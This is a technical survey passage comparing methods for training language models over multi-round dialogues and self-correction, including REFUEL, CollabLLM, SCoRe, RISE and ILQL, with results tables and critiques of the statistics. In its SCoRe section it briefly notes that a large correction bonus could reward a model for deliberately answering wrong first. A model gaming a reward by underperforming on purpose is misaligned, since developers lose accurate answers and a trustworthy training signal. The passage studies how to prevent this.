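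Gao and colleagues emphasise that the REFUEL model overtook Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters in long dialogues. It scored 57.2% against 53.0% in the fourth round and 58.6% against 55.4% in the fifth. The larger model was still well ahead on average across all five rounds, at 61.2%.

The first iteration of REFUEL also separates the effect of training a model on conversations it wrote itself from the effect of refreshing them during training, which the word "online" tends to conflate. The starting model generated the whole data set before training began, so the conversations could have been saved to a file and count as offline data. Training on them produced a 56.3% win rate, and generating a new set with the updated model added only 0.3 points. In this experiment, using histories the model had written itself helped, but there is little sign that refreshing them during training mattered.

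### Noise, conversation length and the simulated user

With 500 test prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of √(0.5 · 0.5 / 500), or about 2.2 points. If the results are independent, the difference between two win rates has a standard error of about 3.2 points. Averaging over five rounds reduces the noise, but by less than five separate tests would, because all the rounds come from the same 500 dialogues. The gain of roughly 2.5 points from fresh histories could therefore be chance in any one comparison, but this is less likely because the gain appears with all three training methods. REFUEL's 10-point lead over last round mixed in the fifth round is much less likely to be chance. Its lead over the 70-billion-parameter model in late rounds could be chance.

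Conversation length also differs between the conditions. UltraInteract contains few long dialogues, so only 3% of the examples with recorded histories have five rounds, compared with 20% of those generated with the simulated user. Last-round training therefore included about 2,050 examples of a fifth response with recorded histories and about 12,800 with fresh ones. Some of the improvement in the fifth-round win rate, from 48.4% to 57.8%, may come from training on more of these examples. This explanation fits REFUEL less well. REFUEL trains on one random round per conversation, so its first iteration included only about 2,500 examples of a fifth response, yet its fifth-round win rate was already 59.4%.

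Gao and colleagues tried to correct for length by weighting each round's win rate by the share of dialogues of that length. On this measure, last round mixed rises to 55.6%, ahead of last round online at 54.2%, and all rounds mixed reaches 55.9%, compared with 56.6% for REFUEL. But they weighted each condition by its own training data, so the first round counts for 54% of the result in the recorded-history conditions and only 20% in REFUEL. If every condition is weighted by the recorded dialogues, REFUEL scores 55.5%, slightly less than the two mixed conditions. This experiment therefore shows no benefit from fresh histories for users whose conversations are mostly one or two rounds long.

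The simulated user is another concern. Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters played the user in both training and testing, so the models trained on fresh histories had practised with the test user and the last-round-mixed model had not. Llama was instructed to decide which question to ask next, so the trained models also had no practice with users who misunderstand an answer or give up. *Grounded in Reality* (2025) argues that nobody can yet build a realistic simulator for fields such as medicine or law, and proposes learning from logs instead.

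A higher win rate also doesn't mean more correct answers. In a printed example, the user asks for the smallest number of square tiles that will cover a floor of 8 m 47 cm by 7 m 77 cm. The correct answer is 13,431, using 7 cm tiles. The REFUEL model converted 7 m 77 cm to 877 cm in its first response, used the resulting area in all five rounds, and never got close to the correct number. Gao and colleagues chose the example to show that REFUEL builds on its earlier answers instead of repeating the calculation. The model does this, but it reuses its mistake as well.

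### User questions fixed in advance

In a second experiment, Gao and colleagues replaced the simulated user with stored user questions and made the conversation lengths the same in every condition. They trained only the last four layers of Llama 3, generated new data for each batch of 32, and left out the last-round-offline condition.

| Win rate (%), REBEL-based conditions | Anthropic HH | UltraInteract |
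|---|---|---|
| Last round mixed | 79.6 | 70.4 |
| Last round online | 80.2 | 73.4 |
| All rounds mixed | 78.6 | 34.4 |
| REFUEL | 82.8 | 79.6 |

On Anthropic HH, a set of dialogues between people and an assistant, all four conditions were within about four points of each other. On UltraInteract, the all-rounds-mixed model's win rate was only 34.4%, less than half of REFUEL's. Gao and colleagues give no explanation.

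Their other measurements rule out some explanations. The RLOO version of the same condition also fell, to 33.3%, so the REBEL loss is not the cause. The reward model scored the collapsed model much lower than the others, so GPT-4's preferences are not the cause either. The collapsed model's KL divergence from its starting point was 61, about the same as the 63 for last round online, so it had not moved unusually far.

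Recorded histories alone cannot explain the collapse either, because the last-round-mixed model also trained on them and won 70.4% of its comparisons. About 59% of the dialogues in UltraInteract have a single round, so they contain no earlier response that could differ from the model's own. If the collapsed model had still won 70% of these, it would have scored at least 41% overall, even if it had lost every longer dialogue. If the test dialogues have the same mix of lengths, the model's single-round answers must also have got worse. This looks more like a failure of training than an effect of unfamiliar histories, and the 45-point gap does not measure covariate shift.

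The effect of fresh histories is easier to see in last-round training, where they added 3.0 points on UltraInteract and 0.6 on Anthropic HH. Neither difference is clearly larger than the noise. REFUEL added another 6.2 and 2.6 points, but it also trains every round. More of the dialogues in Anthropic HH have several rounds, so shorter conversations do not explain the smaller effects there. Perhaps an answer in everyday conversation depends less on the assistant's earlier answers than a step in a reasoning problem does.

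On UltraInteract, last round mixed received the highest score from the reward model, 0.93 against 0.87 for REFUEL, but its win rate was nine points lower than REFUEL's. A developer who looked only at the training reward would have chosen the wrong model. Last round mixed also improved faster at the beginning, and REFUEL overtook it only later in training. Gao and colleagues suggest that REFUEL starts slowly because it spreads its training over all the rounds. With a small enough training budget, recorded histories might therefore have produced better results.

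### CollabLLM: offline and online versions of one method

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, trained a model to help with writing, coding and mathematics over several rounds. They wanted it to ask a question when a request was unclear, which rewards for immediate helpfulness tend to discourage. Their solution was to score each response by its simulated future:

score(response | history) = average of R(whole conversation) over simulated continuations

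GPT-4o-mini plays the user and receives a goal the assistant can't see, such as the article the user wants to end up with. From each candidate response, the simulation runs three continuations of up to two rounds. R is the sum of task success and another model's rating of the interaction, minus a penalty for long conversations. This is close to the Q in REFUEL, but cut off after two rounds.

In one example, a user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. One response writes the code, guessing that the user also wants to remove punctuation and common words, while another asks about these details first. A judge of immediate helpfulness preferred the code, but the question scored much higher when the rest of the conversation was simulated. In a comparison on the document task, training with scores based on simulated futures also produced better models than training with scores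 for the immediate response.

The offline version shows that a model can be trained for a multi-round objective on recorded data. GPT-4o wrote several responses in each round, the responses were ranked using their simulated futures, and the conversation continued from the best one. Each task had 500 conversations, averaging about five rounds. Offline DPO trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on the resulting pairs of better and worse responses. Online DPO started from that trained model and used it in the simulations.

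| | Document similarity (BLEU) | Code pass rate (%) | Maths accuracy (%) | Interactivity: documents | Interactivity: code | Interactivity: maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 32.2 | 9.3 | 11.0 | 46.0 | 22.0 | 44.0 |
| Offline DPO | 36.4 | 12.3 | 15.5 | 82.0 | 46.7 | 50.0 |
| Online DPO | 36.8 | 13.0 | 16.5 | 92.0 | 52.0 | 60.0 |

BLEU measures the overlap in wording with the target article, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated interactivity. The offline stage accounts for at least 80% of the total improvement on each measure of task success. The online stage added 0.4 to 1.0 points, and on the 200 maths problems one point is two more correct answers. It raised interactivity more clearly, by 5 to 10 points, but a model's rating of the interaction was part of the reward, so any extra training would be expected to affect this score.

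The comparison also can't show how much of the online gain is due to fresh data, because online DPO added another pass of training and changed the responses and histories from GPT-4o's to the model's own at the same time. Another pass over the recorded pairs would have been a useful control. In the offline data, GPT-4o also continued the conversation after each candidate response, so a question was credited for how GPT-4o used the user's answer. A much smaller model may use the same answer less well, and only the online data reflects this.

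The other online version gave mixed results. Wu and colleagues first trained a model to imitate the best recorded responses, then trained it further with PPO, a policy-gradient method. PPO raised document similarity from 35.2 to 38.5 and the code pass rate from 11.7% to 14.0%, but maths accuracy fell from 13.5% to 13.0% and interactivity on maths from 58 to 52. In a study where 201 people wrote documents with an assistant, satisfaction was 17.6% higher with CollabLLM than with the starting model. The study did not compare the offline and online versions.

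### Later comparisons in tutoring and simulation

Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues found a larger difference in their tutoring experiments. They compared their online method with a multi-round form of DPO that used fixed data, starting both from the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. On 500 unseen maths problems, they measured how much the dialogue raised a simulated student's success rate and how often the tutor gave away the solution.

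| Tutor | Rise in success rate (points) | Solution given away (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 11.3 | 29.3 |
| Multi-round DPO on fixed data | 16.4 | 35.6 |
| Online training, penalty 1.25 | 29.1 | 15.1 |

The DPO tutor helped students more than the starting model did, apparently in part because it gave away more answers. Online training did better on both measures at every penalty for poor tutoring from 0.5 to 1.5. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues attribute the weakness of DPO to "context drift", meaning that the histories always come from an older version of the model. Their results can't confirm this, because the online tutor also used a different algorithm (GRPO), trained on rewards for whole dialogues, and practised with the same student model that appeared in the test.

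Some evidence suggests that preference training on fixed data holds up in longer tutoring dialogues. *Towards Pedagogically Aligned LLM Tutors for Math Mistake Remediation* (2026) describes work from 2024 in which DPO and two related methods guided students better than plain imitation, with gains that remained stable as dialogues became longer. However, this comparison with imitation does not rule out a larger gain from training on fresh histories.

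Some developers use the two kinds of data in sequence. *IntentRL* (2026) trains a model to ask clarifying questions before it starts a research task. The first stage uses 2,347 rounds of dialogue that a stronger model wrote in advance, expanded from 50 initial examples. The second stage uses a simulated user, because the model's own questions may lead the conversation away from those dialogues. This user objects when a question repeats an earlier one or has little to do with what the user wants, so the model gets feedback on its own questions over a whole conversation.

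Other experiments reuse only the task and generate everything else fresh. *MIMESIS* does this with a learned simulator that stays fixed. To give feedback on individual responses, it uses the simulated user's private thoughts and reactions to write coaching notes on each one, whereas REFUEL generates a second continuation. The notes guide training, but the model doesn't see them when it talks to the user.

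Some methods still use recorded histories even though their names suggest otherwise. *UserArena* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) trains a simulated shopper with a method called on-policy trajectory distillation. For each example, the current model adds one new response to a real shopper's recorded history, and a frozen teacher model supplies a target for every token. The teacher also sees a summary of what the shopper wanted over the whole session. The model therefore practices continuing its own partial response, but never a session it generated itself, which puts the data in the same category as "last round mixed". The simulator is tested in two modes. In one, it predicts a real shopper's next action from the recorded history. In the other, it shops freely until the session ends, so its earlier actions determine what it sees next.

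## Learning to correct one's own mistakes from recorded and fresh attempts

In dialogue experiments, the simulated user complicates every comparison between recorded and fresh histories. A simpler task removes the user. The model answers a problem, receives a fixed instruction to look for errors, and answers again. Asked how far the runner goes in four weeks, it might first answer 20 kilometres and then correct this to 40. The history before the second answer is

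s₂ = (x, y₁, p)

where x is the problem, y₁ the first answer and p the instruction. Only y₁ changes as the model trains, so any covariate shift comes from the model's own first answers.

Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) studied this task at Google DeepMind in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*. They gave the model the same instruction whether its first answer was right or wrong, so it had to decide for itself whether to change anything. They found that training on recorded corrections failed in two ways, and developed SCoRe, a method that uses fresh attempts.

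### Two ways to imitate recorded corrections

Both supervised baselines start from two-attempt transcripts that Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote for MATH, a set of competition problems. STaR trains the model to imitate only the transcripts in which a wrong answer became right. Kumar and colleagues ran it three times in succession. Pair-SFT pairs a wrong answer with a right answer to the same problem that the model did not write in reply to it. Kumar and colleagues also trained a version of each baseline with added examples in which both answers were right, to discourage the model from changing right answers to wrong ones.

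| Training | First answer right (%) | Second answer right (%) | Wrong to right (%) | Right to wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 41.4 | 4.6 | 15.8 |
| STaR | 55.4 | 41.2 | 5.4 | 19.6 |
| STaR with right-to-right examples | 53.6 | 54.0 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| Pair-SFT | 52.4 | 54.2 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| Pair-SFT with right-to-right examples | 55.0 | 55.0 | 0 | 0 |

When the untrained model revised its answers, it spoiled far more than it fixed. STaR made this worse, presumably because every training transcript contained a successful change. The best baseline, Pair-SFT, gained 1.8 points from the second attempt, fixing 27 answers and spoiling 18 among 500 test problems, a gain that could easily be chance. After the right-to-right examples were added, Pair-SFT changed no answers from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

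### Telling covariate shift from behaviour collapse

Kumar and colleagues attribute these results to two causes. The first is covariate shift, which occurs because the recorded mistakes came from the starting model and the trained model makes different ones. The second is behaviour collapse, in which the model learns a single way of responding, usually repeating its first answer with few or no changes. A collapsed model fails even on the histories it trained on.

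To detect collapse, they measured how much of the text changed between the two answers, as a share of their combined length. The untrained model sometimes rewrote large parts of its answer, whereas both trained models mostly made small edits or none. STaR's edits were about the same size on training problems as on new ones, so it had learned to make small edits rather than making them only because problems were unfamiliar. Pair-SFT's edits differed in size between the two sets.

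To detect covariate shift, they tracked how often the Pair-SFT model corrected a fixed set of first answers from the starting model, and how often it corrected its own first answers, as training went on. The correction rate on the fixed answers rose for training problems and, slightly, for validation problems. The rate on the model's own answers to validation problems fell.

Pair-SFT's first answers were about as accurate after training (52.4% right) as before (52.6%), so better first answers, which would leave only the harder mistakes to correct, probably don't explain the fall in its correction rate on its own answers. A stronger reason for caution about the fall is that it does not appear in the final test, where Pair-SFT corrected slightly more problems than the untrained model.

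The same contrast is clearer in the coding results. Kumar and colleagues trained Gemini 1.0 Pro on MBPP, a set of short Python problems. They then tested it on repairing incorrect programs written by another model, PaLM 2, and on revising its own programs for HumanEval, a separate set of problems.

| Training | PaLM 2's programs repaired (%) | Own first program right (%) | Own second program right (%) | Wrong to right (%) | Right to wrong (%) |
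|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.3 | 53.7 | 56.7 | 7.9 | 4.9 |
| Pair-SFT | 59.8 | 56.1 | 54.3 | 4.3 | 6.1 |
| SCoRe | 60.6 | 52.4 | 64.6 | 15.2 | 3.0 |

Pair-SFT was almost as good as SCoRe at repairing PaLM 2's programs, but it made its own programs worse when it revised them. Repairing PaLM 2's programs was the easier test because all of them were wrong, so the model never had to leave a correct program alone. This does not explain the whole difference, because Pair-SFT repaired only about 10% of its own wrong programs, compared with 17% for the untrained model. These percentages correspond to only 7 and 13 programs, since HumanEval has just 164 problems.

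### Why fresh attempts can still end in copying

If the current model writes every first answer during training, the training histories match those in use, which removes the covariate shift. Kumar and colleagues tried this with an ordinary policy-gradient method that rewarded only the second answer. Both answers became more accurate, since the same parameters produce both, but the gap in accuracy between them did not grow. The model soon learned to leave most of its answers unchanged.

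A short calculation shows why copying is so attractive. Let a₁ and a₂ be the accuracy of the first and second answers, b the share of right answers that the model spoils, and f the share of wrong answers that it fixes. Then

a₂ = a₁(1 − b) + (1 − a₁)f

On MATH, the untrained model changes about 30% of its correct first answers to wrong ones (b) and fixes about 10% of its wrong ones (f). Copying every first answer would reduce both rates to zero and raise second-attempt accuracy (a₂) from 41.4% to 52.6%. With b unchanged, f would have to rise to about 33% to produce the same gain. Once the model has learned to copy, any improvement in its first answers also improves its second answers.

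Copying also removes the data the model needs to learn anything else, because policy-gradient training can only reinforce responses that the model produces, and a model that always copies never produces a successful correction. Kumar and colleagues point out that a model can earn full reward on the training problems either by correcting its mistakes or by getting the answer right first time. Only correction helps with the mistakes it makes on new problems, but the reward does not favour it.

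### SCoRe's two stages and its bonus

SCoRe's first stage takes away the option of improving the first answer. It maximises the average of

r(y₂) − β₂ · KL( π(·|x), π_ref(·|x) )

where r is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and π_ref is the starting model. The KL penalty keeps the first answers close to the starting model's. (A much weaker penalty applies to the second answers.) Copying can then raise the second answer only to the starting model's accuracy, and to go further the model has to correct mistakes.

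The second stage starts from the resulting model and trains both answers. The first earns r(y₁), and the second earns

r(y₂) + α · ( r(y₂) − r(y₁) )

with α = 10. Correcting a wrong answer therefore earns 11, repeating a right one earns 1, a second wrong answer earns 0, and spoiling a right answer costs 10.

With a bonus this large, a model could earn more reward by deliberately getting the first answer wrong. A wrong answer followed by a right one earns 11 in total, while two right answers earn only 2. SCoRe avoids this by training each answer only on its own reward, so the first answer gets no credit for a later correction. REFUEL and *CollabLLM* instead score a response by how the rest of the conversation turns out.

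Some SCoRe experiments also combined recorded data with fresh attempts. Kumar and colleagues added recorded first answers from the starting model and had the current model write fresh corrections to them. They found this especially useful in the second stage when problems were scarce, because by then the model's own first answers had come to differ from the starting model's.

### How much of the gain is correction

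On MATH, SCoRe's first answers were right 60.0% of the time and its second answers 64.4%. Kumar and colleagues emphasise that the change in accuracy between attempts improved by 15.6 points, from a loss of 11.2 before training to a gain of 4.4. Most of this improvement came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones, which happened on 1.4% of problems instead of 15.8%. The model corrected wrong answers on 5.8% of problems, up from 4.6%. A model that repeated its first answer every time would have achieved 11.2 of the 15.6 points. But SCoRe had fewer mistakes left to correct, and it fixed 14.5% of them, up from about 10%.

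The coding results are better evidence of correction. On HumanEval, SCoRe got slightly more programs wrong on the first attempt than the untrained model did (78 versus 76), but it repaired 25 of its wrong programs, while the untrained model repaired 13.

Kumar and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time and measured the effect on MATH.

| Condition | First answer right (%) | Second answer right (%) | Difference (points) |
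|---|---|---|---|
| Full SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 | +4.4 |
| Training on single attempts only | 61.8 | 59.4 | −2.4 |
| No first stage | 59.2 | 61.4 | +2.2 |
| No bonus | 60.0 | 62.6 | +2.6 |
| STaR in place of policy-gradient training in the second stage | 56.2 | 58.4 | +2.2 |
| No fresh first answers | 60.4 | 60.6 | +0.2 |

Removing the fresh first answers left first-attempt accuracy unchanged but cut the gain from revising from 22 problems to 1, a drop that is unlikely to be chance. Removing the first stage led to 11 fewer solved problems, and removing the bonus led to 9 fewer, but differences of that size could be chance.

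Covariate shift may also limit SCoRe. Kumar and colleagues trained a model to make two attempts, then asked it for ten, and accuracy rose only slightly after the second. They suggest that each further revision changes the distribution of answers, so the model soon faces histories unlike those in training.

They also trained a small open model, Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters, on three attempts, extending the first stage to improve the second answer and then the third. On MATH, the three answers were right 16.6%, 18.4% and 23.2% of the time after the first stage, and 23.0%, 24.0% and 24.0% after the second. The final model is better overall, but its first answer is now nearly as accurate as its third, so it gains little from revising despite the bonus.

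An outside test found no advantage for SCoRe over plain multi-round training. Jiang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *PAG*, reimplemented SCoRe because the original code is not public. With Qwen2.5 (1.5 billion parameters), the second answer was right 63.9% of the time with SCoRe and 64.0% with plain training. With Llama 3 (8 billion), the figures were 35.2% and 35.4%. SCoRe made the Qwen model change its answers more often, so preventing collapse did not by itself produce better answers.

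Jiang and colleagues propose having the model judge its first answer and revise it only if it finds an error. Training rewards correct judgements as well as correct answers, so the model can't do well by approving everything. Without a separate first stage, this raised final accuracy to 65.2% for Qwen and 36.7% for Llama.

### RISE: collecting new attempts in batches

An earlier method, RISE, falls between a fixed data set and continuous fresh generation. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Recursive Introspection*, repeat the following steps:

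1. The current model attempts each training problem. After a wrong answer, it receives a message that the answer is incorrect and tries again, up to a set number of times.
2. The developer attaches a better answer to the failed attempts, either from a stronger model or by choosing the best of 16 new answers from the current model.
3. The developer trains the model to imitate the responses, giving more weight to those with higher rewards.
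4. The improved model produces new attempts, which join all the earlier data for the next training run.

The loop closely resembles DAgger, except that the corrections don't have to come from an expert.

Qu and colleagues tested RISE on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, scoring the majority vote over five successive answers. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 reached 39.2% accuracy after first imitating multi-round transcripts from a stronger model. One pass through the RISE loop raised this to 50.7%, and a second to 55.0%. A majority vote over five independent answers from the final model reached 51.0%, so seeing its earlier attempts helped the model somewhat.

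They helped less when the model supplied its own corrections. After one pass, Llama 3 reached 73.8% with five successive answers and 80.7% with five independent ones. Qu and colleagues expected that closing this gap would take many more passes or fully online training, but they lacked the computing power to try.

Training on corrections to the model's own attempts reportedly worked better than training on a stronger model's answers alone. But in an experiment that swapped two models' attempts, a model's own mistakes were not always the best training data.

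| Model trained | Source of the attempts | First answer right (%) | Vote over five successive answers right (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Mistral 7B | 35.3 | 59.2 | 23.9 |
| Mistral 7B | Llama 2 7B | 38.2 | 62.7 | 24.5 |
| Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 7B | 35.6 | 50.7 | 15.1 |
| Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B | 27.1 | 45.2 | 18.1 |

The source of the attempts mainly affected the first answer. Each model improved at least as much over five attempts when trained on the other's mistakes as when trained on its own. Qu and colleagues nevertheless suggest that the weaker model's mistakes are more instructive and that a weak model struggles to learn from a stronger model's mistakes.

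This seems to conflict with SCoRe's results, but the tasks differ. RISE's message always tells the model that its answer is wrong, even when the answer is right, so the model never has to judge its own work. It may have learned to solve the problem again while mostly ignoring the previous attempt, and then it would hardly matter where that attempt came from. The vote also hides some of the harm when the model changes a right answer to a wrong one.

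### Telling the model when it is wrong

A model gains nothing by copying its previous answer if it gets another attempt only when that answer was wrong. Chung, Du and Fu (2025), in *Learning from Failures in Multi-Attempt Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model this way. Each problem allowed between one and five attempts, and the model was told after each failure that its answer was wrong. Ordinary PPO was enough to train it, with no separate first stage or bonus.

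On five maths benchmarks, a second attempt raised the model's success rate from 45.6% to 52.5%, compared with a rise from 42.3% to 43.2% for the same model trained on single attempts. Chung and colleagues argue that SCoRe needs its two stages because its model is never told whether the first answer was right, which gives it a strong incentive to repeat that answer. The comparison is limited because their test uses an answer checker to decide when to stop, so a second attempt can never spoil a right answer and the model doesn't have to recognise its own mistakes.

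Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-turn LLM Reasoning*, use an even simpler message in their method, UFO. The problems come from an ordinary single-round data set, the model writes all the attempts, and the reply to a wrong answer is just a request to try again. A right answer earns half as much with each additional attempt. To discourage repetition, the developer subtracts

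λ · (1 − E/T)

where T is the number of attempts, E the number of different answers among them, and λ sets the size of the penalty.

Liu and colleagues found that after single-round training, a model that failed a problem gave exactly the same answer all five times in about 70% of cases. Single-round training makes a model's answers less varied, which could explain this repetition without the learned copying that Kumar and colleagues observed. A model that gives its most likely answer 93% of the time would repeat it five times in a row in 70% of cases even if the history had no effect on its answers.

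A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with UFO succeeded within five attempts 88.5% of the time, compared with 79.7% after single-round training on the same maths problems. Four other models gained between 5.5 and 10.9 points. Most results on other subjects also improved, but one Llama model fell from 44.5% to 39.8% on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions. *DRIFT* (2026) applies importance weights to fixed data for the same kind of task.

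Fresh attempts do not help a model that lacks the underlying skill. *Do LLMs Need Inherent Reasoning Before Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) describes models with weak Korean reasoning that were trained with GRPO and then given wrong solutions to maths problems in Korean. Reinforcement learning alone did not teach them to correct the errors.

Later work asks how much credit each attempt should get. If p₁ is the chance that the first attempt succeeds and p₂ the chance that the second succeeds after a failure, the chance of success within two attempts is

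p₁ + (1 − p₁)p₂

Raising p₁ by one point raises this total by only 1 − p₂ points, because the second attempt would have corrected some of the failures anyway. With p₂ = 0.3, a right first answer should therefore get a weight of 0.7. *Learning to Correct* (Ildiz, Gozeten and colleagues, 2026) shows that weighting all right answers equally overemphasizes early attempts. Its corrected weights produced the highest success rate within two attempts on MATH, mainly by improving second answers.

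A developer who wants good first answers needs to weight the attempts differently. *ReAPO* (Dao, Morton-Ferguson and colleagues, 2026) uses retries during training but tests only the first answer. It scores each attempt separately, so a failed attempt gets no credit when the retry succeeds. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained this way averaged 31.0% accuracy on seven maths and science benchmarks, compared with 28.8% for ordinary GRPO. The share of retries that repeated the failed answer quickly fell to almost zero.

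Dao and colleagues also tried asking a 0.6-billion-parameter model for a second attempt after every first answer, right or wrong. This used more text and gave lower accuracy than retrying only after failures.

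## Training on a fixed set of conversations by weighting and value estimates

A developer who can't generate fresh attempts during training can train the model to imitate recorded conversations, but the model then learns the bad responses along with the good ones. Imitating only the conversations that ended well avoids this, but it also discards every good response in a conversation that later went wrong. Two kinds of methods make fuller use of the recorded rewards. Value methods estimate how much reward each response leads to and steer the model towards the better ones. Weighting methods still imitate the recorded conversations but give some more influence than others.

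### Why an unrecorded response looks better than it is

REFUEL estimates the value of a response by letting the conversation run on from it. With a fixed log this is impossible, so value methods train a network to predict value from the recorded outcomes. They usually rely on a recursion called the Bellman equation:

Q(s_h, y_h) = average over replies of [ r_h + max_y Q(s_{h+1}, y) ]

The value of a response is the reward in its own round plus the value of the best response to whatever history comes next.

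Taking the maximum causes trouble when the data are fixed. The network can base its estimate for a recorded response on what happened, but it has to extrapolate for any other response, and some of those estimates will be too high. Suppose a tutor could give ten unrecorded hints, all worth 0.5, and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest estimate will then be about 0.65 on average. That overestimate becomes part of the target for the previous round, so the error spreads back towards the start of the conversation. In live training, the model would try the hint, get 0.5 and lower its estimate, but it can't make that correction from a fixed log. Levine and colleagues describe offline reinforcement learning as answering "what if" questions about actions nobody took, and point out that maximising the expected reward adds to the distribution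 shift.

### Implicit Language Q-Learning

The 2022 method of Snell and colleagues, Implicit Language Q-Learning (ILQL), never uses the value of an unrecorded action as a training target. It trains two estimates, Q for each recorded action and V for each history. The target for Q is the immediate reward plus the (slightly discounted) V of the next history. V in turn follows the Q values of the recorded actions, with a lopsided squared error:

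τ · (Q − V)² if Q is above V, and (1 − τ) · (Q − V)² if it is below

At τ = 0.5, V is the ordinary average. As τ approaches 1, V approaches the highest value among the recorded actions. Suppose that at similar points in a log, one tutor in ten asks a question worth 1 and the others say something worth 0. The average is 0.1, but V is 0.5 at τ = 0.9 and 0.92 at τ = 0.99. Q is still trained with ordinary squared error, so it averages over the other side's replies, and a lucky reply doesn't make a poor response look good.

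To generate text, ILQL combines the value estimates with a second model that has simply imitated the log:

π(a | s) is proportional to π_data(a | s) · exp( c · [Q(s, a) − V(s)] )

Here a is the next token and c sets how much weight the values get. At this stage Q does have to provide values for tokens that are not in the log, because the imitating model gives almost every token some probability. Snell and colleagues therefore add a small training penalty that lowers the Q values of tokens other than the recorded one.

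A simpler approach estimates the value of a response by averaging the outcomes that followed it in the log. This single-step estimate is too low for a good opening that is usually followed by poor responses. If most tutors who ask a student to draw the problem then explain the drawing badly, the average is low, even though the best conversations begin the same way. ILQL can still rate the request highly because it bases its estimate on the best recorded continuations. Snell and colleagues built a data set with this structure for the word game Wordle. ILQL rated the better opening higher, while the single-step method favored the safer one.

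They also tested the method on dialogues in which a model asks questions about a hidden picture. The questioner loses a point for every round in which another model can't identify the picture from the conversation. Two other versions of the reward subtract two points whenever the answer is a plain yes or no, and the stricter one also penalises other uninformative answers.

| Method | No penalty | Yes/no penalty | Stricter penalty |
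|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of all the data | −5.25 | −10.85 | −15.16 |
| Imitation of selected data | −5.07 | −7.48 | −9.13 |
| Single-step value estimates | −5.14 | −5.91 | −7.63 |
| ILQL | −5.21 | −5.57 | −6.57 |

When the reward has no penalty, the questions people asked in the log were already good, and the four methods' scores differ by no more than the noise. When the reward differs from what those people were trying to do, value estimates help a great deal. Single-step estimates provide most of that gain without the full recursion, achieving 94% of ILQL's improvement over plain imitation with the first penalty and 88% with the second. The ILQL model trained with the stricter penalty scored −5.29 when scored without it, so avoiding yes/no questions hardly slowed it down.

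These experiments used GPT-2 small, a tiny model by present standards. Training took about twice as long as ordinary supervised training and needed three networks, two of which must also run when the model generates text. Snell and colleagues also tried training a single model with the value estimates as weights, multiplying the loss for each recorded token by exp(c · [Q − V]). This scored −5.96 with the yes/no penalty, slightly below −5.57, but the results varied about six times as much with the choice of settings. They suspect that a few very large weights made the training signal noisy.

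### Importance weights over a whole conversation

An importance weight corrects for the fact that someone else wrote the log. For a whole conversation, it is the product of probability ratios that Zhu and colleagues measured, with the data-collecting policy in place of their original model:

w = [π(y₁|s₁) / π_data(y₁|s₁)] · [π(y₂|s₂) / π_data(y₂|s₂)] · … · [π(y_H|s_H) / π_data(y_H|s_H)]

Averaging w times the reward over the log estimates the new policy's expected reward without collecting new conversations. This requires the probability of every recorded response under the data-collecting policy, which is unavailable if people wrote the responses. The data-collecting policy must also have some chance of giving every response the new policy might give.

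Each conversation's weight w is the product of its ratios across rounds. Each ratio averages 1 over the log, but a few conversations may have very large weights and dominate the result. A common measure of the lost precision is the effective sample size, the number of unweighted conversations that would give about the same precision. It equals the number of recorded conversations divided by the average of w². If the squared ratio averages 1.5 in each round, independently of the other rounds, the average of w² is 1.5⁵ ≈ 7.6 after 5 rounds and 1.5²⁰ ≈ 3,300 after 20. A log of 10,000 conversations then has an effective sample size of about 1,300 if the conversations last 5 rounds, and about 3 if they last 20.

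A figure of 1.5 is optimistic for a model that has changed a lot. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning made a typical full response about 100 times as likely. At that rate, 10,000 conversations would be worth at most about one after two rounds.

Levine and colleagues review several remedies. Dividing the weights by their sum reduces the noise but introduces some bias. A reward in round 3 depends only on the first three responses, so its weight can leave out the later ratios, but this doesn't help when the reward arrives at the end. They report that even with both changes, the estimates are often too noisy to be useful. Another option is to correct only for the current response and ignore the difference in histories, but this brings back the bias from covariate shift.

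Other methods estimate the ratio of the two history distributions directly. They help when many routes lead to the same state, such as a robot's position. In a dialogue, the state is the whole transcript, which only one route can produce, so the ratio for a history is again the product of all the earlier ratios. The problem is milder in online training, where the same weights correct for data only a few updates old and the ratios stay close to 1.

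### Weighting each conversation by its reward

Mukherjee, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Clarify by Reinforcement Learning Through Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning*, avoid the ratios with an inequality. For any positive number u, u ≥ 1 + log u. Substituting w for u and multiplying by a reward R that is never negative gives

average of w · R ≥ average of R · [ log π(y₁|s₁) + … + log π(y_H|s_H) ] + constant

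where both averages run over the log. Maximising the right-hand side is ordinary supervised training, except that each response counts in proportion to the final reward of its conversation.

The two sides are equal when the new policy matches the data-collecting one, so any policy that raises the right-hand side above that shared value must also have a higher average reward than the data-collecting policy. The guarantee is modest because the bound loosens quickly. For a conversation that has become 100 times as likely, w is 100 but 1 + log w is only 5.6. Suppose half the recorded responses to a prompt have a reward of 0.5 and half have a reward of 0.9. The policy that maximises the right-hand side gives the better response 64% of the time, which raises the average reward from 0.70 to 0.76, compared with 0.9 for a policy that always gives the better response.

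A second version, SWiFt, compares several conversations about the same task. It subtracts their mean reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. Conversations with below-average rewards therefore get negative weights, and training makes them less likely. The guarantee doesn't hold for negative weights, because multiplying an inequality by a negative number reverses it. With negative weights, the training objective also improves without limit as the probability of a poor response approaches zero. In the experiments, training stopped after one pass through the data, which limits this effect.

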